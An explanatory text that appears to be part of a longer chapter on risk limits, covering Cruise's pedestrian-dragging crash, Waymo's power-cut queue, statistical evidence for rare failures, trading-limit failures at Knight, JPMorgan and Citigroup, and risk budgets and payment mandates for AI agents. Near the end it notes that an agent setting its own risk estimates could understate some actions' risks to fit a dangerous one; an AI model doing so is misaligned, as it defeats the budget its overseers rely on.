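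### Cruise's fallback dragged a pedestrian

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran level 4 robotaxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the following sequence from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

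| Time after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and find the car already moving |
| 5.8 s | The software detects a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car |
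| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains why the car moved. After a collision, the software either kept the car still or pulled it out of traffic, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. It could misjudge a collision with someone low on the ground. In this case, it classified a frontal impact as a side impact and began to pull the car over. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheel had not slipped.

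A tighter domain wouldn't obviously have helped. The car was driving below the 25 mph limit on an ordinary city street, and the investigators did not mention weather or darkness as a contributing factor. Cruise had decided in advance how the car should respond to a collision, but the car misclassified the situation and pulled over. That is sensible after most minor collisions, but it was about the worst available choice with a person under the car.

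Koopman suspects that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars, which had stalled and blocked traffic, influenced the design. He recommends that after any collision a car wait briefly for remote staff, and that it not move until its software has accounted for every pedestrian nearby, including anyone under the car. The staff connected within five seconds, so even a brief wait might well have prevented the dragging, though the car would have blocked a lane.

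Cruise changed the software in 950 cars so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. But a company whose cars stop and wait for human help needs enough staff to respond.

### Waymo's cars waited for answers

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a large fleet of robotaxis there. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the requests arrived in what the company calls a "concentrated spike". Staff fell behind, so some cars waited for answers, which added to the congestion.

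The workers belong to what Waymo calls its "fleet response" team, which answers requests from the cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo hasn't said in its account how many were on duty or how long the cars waited, but invented figures can show how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. On a normal day 20 requests arrive each minute, and no car waits long. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait 15 minutes.

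The staffing would look generous on any ordinary day, because cars usually run into difficulty independently and their requests for help arrive at different times. A power cut, however, gives hundreds of cars the same difficulty at once.

At a later hearing, the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reported that at least three Waymo vehicles had directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. The surge had also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, so they had trouble reaching someone who could move a car.

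Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency plans and updated training for emergency crews. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they worked well in smaller power cuts.

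This effectively replaces some approvals with a wider limit. The change is probably right, since a remote worker looking through a camera may add little to a rule as simple as a four-way stop. But Waymo's account doesn't include how often the workers had answered "no", which is needed to judge how much protection the company gives up. The 7,000 successful crossings don't reveal this rate either, because a person had confirmed an unknown number of them.

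### How many safe miles are enough

Suppose a regulator decides that a certain failure may occur at most once in every million trips. A company tests its cars for *n* trips and sees no failure. If each trip independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

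(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a hundred trips without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is probably below the regulator's tolerance of one in a million would take three million such trips. The same rule applies to the invoice agent: if the firm checks 1,000 payments and finds nothing wrong, the agent could still be making 375 bad payments in a year of 125,000.

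In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans were dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no more deadly, a company would need

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, because that takes nearly a hundred deaths.

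Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. A fleet with the average death rate used in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would have about a one in three chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would be weak evidence about a fleet's death rate.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles of driving. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles in Waymo's cars up to January of that year. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's employees did the analysis, and they had to adjust for the many minor crashes that human drivers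 never report, but the gap is too wide for modest errors in the comparison to explain. The results are good evidence that the cars were safer overall in the places and conditions where they drove.

A driverless fleet with a good overall record can still have a rare and terrible fault. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports Cruise's estimate that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet would have had a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million miles without such a collision. Cruise would have needed to drive 300 million miles without one to show, from driving alone, that they occurred less than once in 100 million miles.

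The rule of three also tends to underestimate risk, because it assumes that failures are independent and that the car stays the same. Waymo's trouble in the power cut affected many cars at once, so thousands of trips on ordinary days had given hardly any evidence of it. Each software update may also introduce new faults. Companies therefore test rare situations in simulation and on closed tracks instead of waiting for them to happen. Cruise ran simulations to look for repeats of its crash only after the crash had happened, and some of its staff had regarded the scenario as unrealistic.

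### Widening the domain

Companies usually begin with a narrow domain and add to it, because nobody can verify every condition at once. ISO describes this as a repeated process in which the developer can extend or reduce the domain. It calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, where the car should not start driving itself.

International rules for motorway driving have also loosened over time. The first United Nations regulation on level 3 cars, adopted in 2020, let a car keep itself in its lane at up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. These limits in effect restricted the system to traffic jams. An amendment two years later raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

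Evidence gathered in one set of driving conditions counts for less in another. If a fleet has driven 30 million miles without a particular failure, its rate for that failure is below one in 10 million miles. But if only 5% of those miles were in rain, the fleet has 1.5 million rainy miles, and its failure rate in rain could be as high as one in 500,000 miles. The company might reasonably allow light rain first, at lower speeds and on streets its cars already know, then wait for rainy miles to accumulate before allowing more. If it added rain, motorways and a new city together, it would have trouble telling which one caused a rise in crashes.

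Removing the safety driver also widens the operating envelope, even if the cars drive in the same area. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, despite repeated incidents of its cars obstructing emergency crews. A safety driver could have stopped the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian, and perhaps from hitting her. Enlarging the fleet has a similar effect. Waymo's cars asked remote workers for confirmation at dark traffic lights, which worked for a small fleet but became a problem for a large one, even though each car faced the same situation. A limit on the number of cars operating per remote worker on duty would have addressed this directly.

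Regulators can also tighten the limits again. In August 2023, a week after Cruise won permission to expand its paid service, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to scale back its operations. The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, three weeks after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her. The department said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging and that it learned of it from another agency. Regulators who adjust limits according to results depend on companies to report the bad ones.

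### Who checks the domain

The US federal government does not license the conditions in which a driverless car may drive. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that there are also no federal requirements for managing the risks of testing automated vehicles on public roads. Developers can voluntarily send NHTSA a safety self-assessment, but the agency doesn't evaluate it. California requires companies to declare the conditions their cars are designed for and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside them, while many other states require much less.

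NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Electrek reports that in 2026 it stepped up an inquiry into how Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, handles poor visibility. It also reopened the question of whether Waymo had fixed its cars' illegal behaviour around school buses. CBT News reported in November 2026 that the Waymo inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing its software remedy a year earlier. These later incidents show that the remedy was incomplete, but not that it made things worse, because Waymo's fleet may have driven more miles after the update than before it.

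United Nations negotiators have been working on broader rules for automated driving, in which the declared domain is central. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from May, suggested wording for the draft guidance that would count a performance problem as an unreasonable safety risk only if it presented such a risk within the declared domain. That is fair to a company whose car reliably won't drive itself anywhere else. But for a system like the Autopilot of 2016, it could excuse a crash on a type of road where the manufacturer had ruled out the system on paper but still let drivers use it. The wording would be safer if it also required the car to enforce the domain.

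Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the country's risk tolerance into law. It requires safety principles that hold self-driving vehicles to at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", and the authorities assess each vehicle for particular places and circumstances. The government has scheduled the full system for the second half of 2027. Careful and competent drivers cause fewer deaths than the average driver, so a company that used deaths alone to prove its vehicles met the standard would need more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

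## Risk limits in trading

Harm is easier to measure in trading than on the road. Trading firms worry most about losing money, they can set their limits in money, and they usually know by evening how much they lost that day. If limits set in advance work anywhere, they should work in trading. Yet Knight Capital, JPMorgan and Citigroup all had limits in place when they suffered some of the best-known trading failures of the past 15 years.

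### From one order to the whole firm

A trading firm uses several layers of limits, because each layer misses something. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Layer | Example | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Order check | Reject any order above $5 million, or priced more than 5% away from the market | Many small orders that add up |
| Position limit | Hold at most $50 million of one company's shares | A small holding of something very risky |
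| Loss limit | Stop a strategy once it has lost $1 million in a day | A risk that has not yet caused a loss |
| Value at risk | Keep the estimated loss on a bad day below $3 million | How much worse the very worst days could be |
| Kill switch | Cancel all open orders and disconnect from the exchange | Losses on what the firm already holds |

An order check works like the bank's $2,000 limit on the invoice agent and applies to each order separately. The *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading firm, from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), describes how this led to a loss in 2018. A client wanted to transfer 3.5 million shares from another bank, which meant buying and selling the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded the €20 million limit for a single order. Staff split the purchase in two and sent the first part with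 no limit on the price. They didn't see that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale until after the auction had closed. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Nobody was trying to evade the limit, but Citigroup's monitoring software didn't link the two orders, so nothing stopped the purchase from going ahead without the sale that would have offset it.

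A position limit applies to a desk's combined orders, including those still waiting at the exchange. Suppose a desk with a $50 million limit holds $40 million of shares and sends ten buy orders of $10 million each before any are filled. If the software counts only completed trades, it will approve every order, and the desk can end up with $140 million of shares.

### What American brokers have to automate

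In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It applies to brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange, whether they trade with their own money, trade for customers, or let customers send orders under the broker's name. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, the SEC was particularly concerned about this last arrangement and required automated controls that act before a trade.

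These controls have to block several kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital threshold set in advance
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others
- orders in securities that the customer or broker may not trade, or that fail other legal requirements that apply before an order goes in.

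The broker must also restrict its trading systems to authorised people and make sure surveillance staff get an immediate report of each trade. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires the financial and regulatory controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. This keeps enforcement out of the hands of the party that wants to trade. If a hedge fund's own software checked its orders, the fund could loosen the limits when it most wanted to exceed them.

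The rule leaves each broker to set its own limits, and brokers don't always choose well. In 2026, *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, still listed unreasonable capital thresholds for trading desks among its findings. Other firms relied on a vendor's tools without understanding how they worked, or let an exchange set their thresholds without taking part in the decision.

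The rule covers orders no matter how the decision to trade was made, so an AI agent that trades through an American broker faces the same checks as a person. But the rule is meant to protect the broker, other firms and the market. An agent could lose all of a customer's $20,000 in a series of ordinary-sized trades without coming near a threshold. Anyone who gives an agent access to a brokerage account therefore needs a tighter limit of their own, such as a cap on losses.

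### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Order checks and position limits treat $10 million of government bonds and $10 million of a struggling airline's shares alike. Value at risk tries to put both on one scale. A 99% one-day value at risk of $3 million means that, on 99 days out of 100, the firm should lose no more than $3 million. More exactly, if *L* is the loss, it is the smallest amount *v* for which

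P(*L* > *v*) ≤ 1%.

In a year of 250 trading days, the firm should expect to lose more than *v* on two or three of them. Expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst 1% of outcomes, indicates how large those losses are, which value at risk does not.

Value at risk and expected shortfall are close for ordinary market movements. If a portfolio's daily gains and losses follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $10 million, its 99% value at risk is $23.3 million and its expected shortfall is $26.7 million. The two measures can differ greatly when a trader takes a bet with a small chance of a large loss. Suppose a bet has a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million and otherwise loses nothing, ignoring the payment the trader would receive for taking it. The chance of any loss is below 1%, so the value at risk is zero. But the trader loses $100 million in nine-tenths of the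 worst 1% of outcomes and nothing in the rest, so the expected shortfall is $90 million.

| Position | Chance of any loss | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.9% chance of losing $100 million | 0.9% | $0 | $90 million |
| A 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion | 0.9% | $0 | $900 million |
| A 1.1% chance of losing $100 million | 1.1% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Two independent bets, each with a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million | 1.79% | $100 million | $100.8 million |

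Value at risk can stay the same when a possible loss grows tenfold, yet jump from zero to $100 million when that loss becomes slightly more likely.

The last row matters to a firm with more than one desk. The chance that at least one of the two bets fails is 1 − 0.991², or 1.79%, which is above 1%. If two desks take one bet each, both can truthfully report a value at risk of zero while the firm has a value at risk of $100 million. Limiting each desk's value at risk therefore doesn't limit the firm's. Expected shortfall doesn't have this fault. The firm's combined figure is $100.8 million, less than the $180 million the desks would report between them.

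### A trader who optimises against the limit

The gap between the two measures matters more because traders respond to it. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro showed mathematically that a rational investor under a value-at-risk limit may lose more in the worst outcomes than one with no limit.

Their investor starts with some wealth, trades continuously until a fixed date, and wants the highest expected utility from the wealth left at the end, *W*. The investor dislikes risk in the usual way, so each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. The limit requires wealth to stay above a floor *F* except with a small probability *α*:

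P(*W* ≥ *F*) ≥ 1 − *α*.

In an invented example with three possible market outcomes, an investor has $100 million and can buy contracts that each pay $1 in only one outcome. Contracts that pay in a terrible market cost the most relative to their probability of paying, because that is when everybody needs money. With a common form of utility (the logarithm of wealth) and no risk limit, the investor spends in proportion to the probabilities, putting $90 million on the normal outcome, $9 million on the bad one and $1 million on the terrible one. The firm then imposes a 99% value-at-risk limit of $10 million.

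| Market | Chance | Price of $1 paid only then | Final wealth, no limit | Final wealth, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 81.7¢ | $110.2m | $104.4m |
| Bad | 9% | 15.3¢ | $58.8m | $90.0m |
| Terrible | 1% | 3.0¢ | $33.3m | $31.6m |

To comply, the investor must have at least $90 million in the bad outcome, which costs $13.8 million instead of $9 million. The extra money has to come from the other two outcomes, including the terrible one, which the limit does not cover. Value at risk falls from $41.2 million to $10 million, as the firm wanted, but the loss in a terrible market grows from $66.7 million to $68.4 million.

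Basak and Shapiro proved that this pattern holds generally under their assumptions. The investor insures fully against moderate losses and leaves uninsured the worst outcomes, which have a total probability of exactly *α*. As the end date approaches, an investor who is close to missing the floor may also hold more shares than one without a limit, in the hope of getting back above it.

The effect is smaller than the result's reputation suggests. In the numerical cases that Basak and Shapiro tabulated, losses in the worst outcomes were only 1% to 10% larger with a value-at-risk limit than with no limit. The difference was much larger between the value-at-risk limit and their alternative, a limit on the expected size of losses below the floor. In many of their realistic cases, the investor with a value-at-risk limit lost two to ten times as much in the worst outcomes as the investor with a limit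 on expected losses. The investor with the expected-loss limit also always lost less in those outcomes than an investor with no limit.

The proof assumes that prices move without sudden jumps and that the investor can trade at any moment without cost, can buy protection against every outcome, and knows the true probabilities. It also assumes that the firm applies the limit to wealth at one future date. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* challenges that last assumption, because real firms recalculate value at risk as they go. In its model, the firm recalculates continually. A trader under the limit then always takes less risk than one without it, and extreme losses become less likely. Basak and Shapiro report that many of their results still hold when the limit applies repeatedly, so the difference seems to depend on how the firm reassesses the portfolio as well as how often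 the limit applies.

It's easy to see why continual checking helps. Over a single day, and ignoring the small expected return, the 99% value at risk of a shareholding is about 2.33 times its daily volatility times its size. For shares with a daily volatility of 1.26%, a limit of $1 million caps the holding at

$1 million / (2.33 × 0.0126) ≈ $34 million.

A trader who must satisfy that limit at every moment can't build up the large positions the strategy needs, so the limit becomes a plain position limit.

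Another reply, *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, adds price jumps to the model. Because prices might jump, the investor insures more fully, which eases the problem. But an investor who underestimates the jumps will break the limit without meaning to.

### When somebody else bears the loss

Basak and Shapiro's investor at least dislikes large losses. A trader at a bank may not care much whether the bank loses $1 billion or $10 billion, because traders can lose no more than their job and their reputation, as *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) points out. Armstrong (2017) argues in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* that neither value at risk nor expected shortfall restrains people with such preferences.

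A limit on expected shortfall does not stop a trader who is indifferent to the size of a disaster from moving to ever larger and rarer losses. Expected shortfall weights the size of each loss by its probability, so a trader can raise one while lowering the other and stay within the limit. For example, a 0.01% chance of losing $1 billion adds $10 million to the 99% expected shortfall, and so does a 0.001% chance of losing $10 billion. If the second bet pays better, because buyers pay extra for protection against the worst disasters, this trader will prefer it.

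Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, tested whether continual checking also solves this problem. It does if the trader can buy and sell only shares and the limit is strict enough for how profitable the shares are, because it again caps the holding. They argue that the problem returns if the trader can use derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets), because the trader can then sell a bet on a rare disaster, replace it before it expires, and stay within the limit at every moment.

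These proofs concern idealised traders and don't show how often real traders behave this way. But they give good reason to restrict which contracts a trader may use, as well as how much measured risk the trader may take. Armstrong also shows that a limit based on ordinary risk aversion works in reasonable markets. Such a limit gives each possible loss a penalty that grows faster than the loss, so a rare $10 billion loss can no longer count the same as a more likely $1 billion one.

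### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

The failure at Knight came from faulty software, not from anyone trying to get around a limit. The broker, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, used software called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

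In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician forgot the eighth. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it did not detect that they had already been filled.

SMARS made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with unintended positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold, and it lost over $460 million.

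Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account that held the unmatched trades. Its unwanted purchases and sales grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account probably passed the limit almost at once. The orders continued because Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent them.

The limit didn't work well as an alarm threshold either. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions after the trades, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. The tool also lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed positions building up in the account when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell where these came from. Before that, starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent employees 97 emails about a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed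 the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The technicians then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

An automatic limit could have stopped the orders without anybody understanding the fault. Knight might reasonably have found $2 million too tight for a busy holding account, but even a $100 million firm-wide cap would have stopped the orders in about 40 seconds at the average rate. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

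The market access rule already required such a cap. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, but their assessment largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The staff did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

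### JPMorgan's changed measure

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 built up over months, so people had plenty of time to respond to a breached limit. The bank's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, whose value depends on the risk that companies fail to pay their debts. Other traders nicknamed the man behind the positions the London Whale because they were so big.

In January 2012 the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new model that cut the calculated risk by about half. This brought the office back within its limit, although the portfolio was still growing.

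Changing the risk model can increase the shareholding that a limit allows. A limit of $1 million allows $34 million of shares when the model estimates their daily volatility at 1.26%. If a new model estimates it at 0.63%, the same limit allows $68 million, without anyone having to raise the limit or admit to wanting more risk.

Banks sometimes have good reasons to replace a risk model, but a desk that is over its limit should have no say in the choice of model. If a new model halves the estimated risk of an unchanged portfolio, the people in charge can halve the limit too, and relax it only once the model has proved accurate. They can test a 99% model by counting the days when losses exceed its estimate. An accurate model should have two or three such days a year, and ten would be strong evidence that the model is too optimistic.

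The bank had other warnings. According to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*, one of its risk gauges projected in February that the trades could lose $6.3 billion, and a key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The losses came to $6.2 billion. The manager was clearly wrong to dismiss the figure, though the close match is partly luck, because the gauge estimated how bad the losses could get rather than forecasting them.

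The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations uncovered this in the inquiry behind its report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). In passages quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the report accuses the office of manipulating models, disregarding several indicators of rising risk and hiding hundreds of millions of dollars of losses. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) blamed a high-risk strategy, weak management and an inadequate response to important information.

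In practice the bank's limits worked as alarms, since a breach led to a discussion while trading continued. A hard limit on value at risk would have been stronger, but not by much if the bank could still replace the model used to calculate it. A cap on the size of the portfolio would have been cruder but harder to dispute, because it doesn't depend on a model's estimate of risk.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

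On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of share-index units instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

Citigroup's order system had both hard limits and warnings that the trader could override, which the firm called hard and soft blocks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the order through them:

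| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader's mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Stopped by warnings | 0 | $0 |
| Not accepted by the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

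The software put 711 messages in a single pop-up window, and only 18 of them were visible without scrolling. By the PRA's count, 65 were notices of hard limits and the rest were warnings. The trader could cancel everything or override the warnings, and overrode them without reading to the end. The trader then clicked "OK" in another window that correctly showed the total for what remained as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

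The trader had checked one field on the screen for the order's value, so the mistake wasn't pure carelessness. A data feed was down, and the software had used a price of −1 instead of $7,684, so the field showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, that was the number the trader expected. Pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator also missed errors after seeing the change they had asked for. A confirmation window is little help to someone who already believes the number is right.

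The missing data also disabled the most useful warning. Citigroup had a soft limit of $100 million on a basket's total value, which its system called "Wave notional". The order exceeded that limit, but the message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" and was at the bottom of the list. A system that can't calculate the quantity it is meant to limit should block the order, as the trading algorithm did with some of the seven orders it refused.

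The hard limits stopped more than half of the order by value, whatever the trader believed. But they applied to each company's shares separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so orders for hundreds of millions of dollars each got through. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident. The London desk had no such limit, and the FCA concluded that one would have prevented the incident.

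After that, the damage depended on how quickly somebody stepped in, because the algorithm spread the sales across the day. One control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had set this threshold at 5% until March 2020, when it raised the figure because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody had reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. The 2022 edition of FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which gives guidance to American brokers, listed documenting the reasons for changing a threshold and making sure that temporary changes revert.

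The people who were supposed to watch the algorithm didn't stop it either. The usual team was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none of them on. While European share prices fell, that desk was checking newswires and calling other desks to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team's email about the problem arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had noticed an unexpected position growing fast, found the mistake, and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after sending it. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid fines of about £62 million to the two British regulators.

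The accident shows that a warning is a poor final safeguard against a large mistake, because the person who has to heed it is the one who made the mistake. But a single accident can't show that warnings are useless. Traders may correct smaller slips every week because of a pop-up, and those slips never reach a regulator.

Hard limits also stop genuine orders, so firms tend to set them far above the level of normal trading. Within two weeks, Citigroup added the $4 billion basket limit in London, cut the limit for a single company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price control to 5%. It also began blocking orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume. The new basket limit is still about 69 times the size of the intended trade, so it would let through an order with one extra zero. Warnings can help catch errors of that size if traders receive few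 enough warnings to read them.

A hard limit also needs protection against changes by the people it restrains. The PRA found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a maximum-value setting in another trading system 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required.

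## Risk budgets that an AI agent uses up

Citigroup's limit on each company's shares let through hundreds of orders that were far too large in total. Limits on the risk of each action have the same weakness. Suppose each payment the wholesale firm's invoice agent makes has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and the people in charge consider that acceptable. The agent makes 1,000 payments every two working days. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm in that time is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

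A risk budget limits the total risk an agent can take, and each action uses up part of it. Enforcing a limit on each action more strictly doesn't prevent harm that builds up over several steps, because no single action breaks the limit. Requiring approval for each action doesn't reliably prevent it either, since Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers often miss this kind of harm.

### Dividing a total among many actions

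Suppose the people in charge will accept a 1% chance that anything goes wrong during a job of 1,000 actions. They can allow each action a risk of 1% / 1,000, or 0.001%. The total then stays within 1% because of the union bound, a rule of probability which states that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

P(*A*₁ or *A*₂ or … or *Aₙ*) ≤ P(*A*₁) + P(*A*₂) + … + P(*Aₙ*).

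Adding the chances of harm from each action counts an outcome with two harms twice, so the sum can be too high but never too low. This holds even when the actions aren't independent, which matters because one misunderstanding can make hundreds of an agent's actions harmful. For example, if 1,000 actions each have a 0.001% chance of causing harm, the sum is 1%. If the harms are independent, the actual chance of at least one is 0.995%. If a single hidden fault would cause all of them, the chance is only 0.001%, and the agent has been far more cautious than it needed to be.

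It is hard to show that an action is safe enough. By the rule of three, showing that a risk is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 harm-free trials. The invoice agent makes 125,000 payments a year, so a total risk limit of 1% for the year allows each payment a risk of one in 12.5 million. At its current pace, the firm would need 300 years of harm-free payments to confirm that the risk is that low.

How often the allowance is renewed matters as much as its size. If the firm renews a 1% allowance every month, the chance of harm over a year can reach about 11%. If it renews the allowance whenever the agent starts a new session, there is hardly any limit on the total risk. A month without harm doesn't justify renewing the allowance, because the agent still took the risk.

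### Why equal shares waste the budget

Engineers who plan routes for robots use a method called chance-constrained planning, which looks for the best plan whose probability of failure stays below a fixed limit. Suppose an underwater vehicle must travel 100 steps with at most a 1% chance of hitting something. Dividing that risk equally allows 0.01% per step. The real risk is 0.001% per step in open water, but 0.5% for the one step through a narrow gap. The equal split therefore rules out the gap and forces a long detour, even though most of the allowance for open water goes unused.

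A better division gives the gap 0.6% and each of the other 99 steps 0.004%, for a total of 0.996%. The vehicle can then take the short route and still meet the 1% limit. A planner can find such a division by starting with equal shares, moving allowance from steps that don't need it to steps that do, and planning the route again. It repeats this until the route stops improving.

A coding agent could similarly spend half of its risk budget on one database change and almost none on each of several hundred edits. The union bound guarantees that the total risk stays within the budget for any division whose shares add up to no more than the budget, if the risk estimates are right. If the agent makes these estimates itself, it can make room for a dangerous action by understating the risk of the others.

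### Spending mandates for shopping agents

A budget in money is simpler because each purchase has a price, so nobody has to estimate a probability. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an AI shopping agent can prove to shops and payment companies that its user has authorised a purchase. Google launched the protocol, and according to AP2, work on the core specification will continue at FIDO, an industry alliance that writes standards for secure login.

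A digitally signed permission, called a mandate, proves that the user authorized a purchase. If the user is present, they see the final basket and approve it. If not, they sign a set of limits beforehand and the agent signs each purchase itself. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers remain wary of giving agents the final say.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits that a user can sign. For example, a mandate for groceries might allow orders of up to $100 from either of two named shops, once a week, with a total budget of $1,000. Before each payment, whoever checks the mandate adds the new amount to what the agent has already spent under it. If the agent has spent $940, a $75 order is within the $100 limit but would take the total to $1,015, so the payment fails. Splitting the order in two wouldn't help, because both halves count toward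 the budget.

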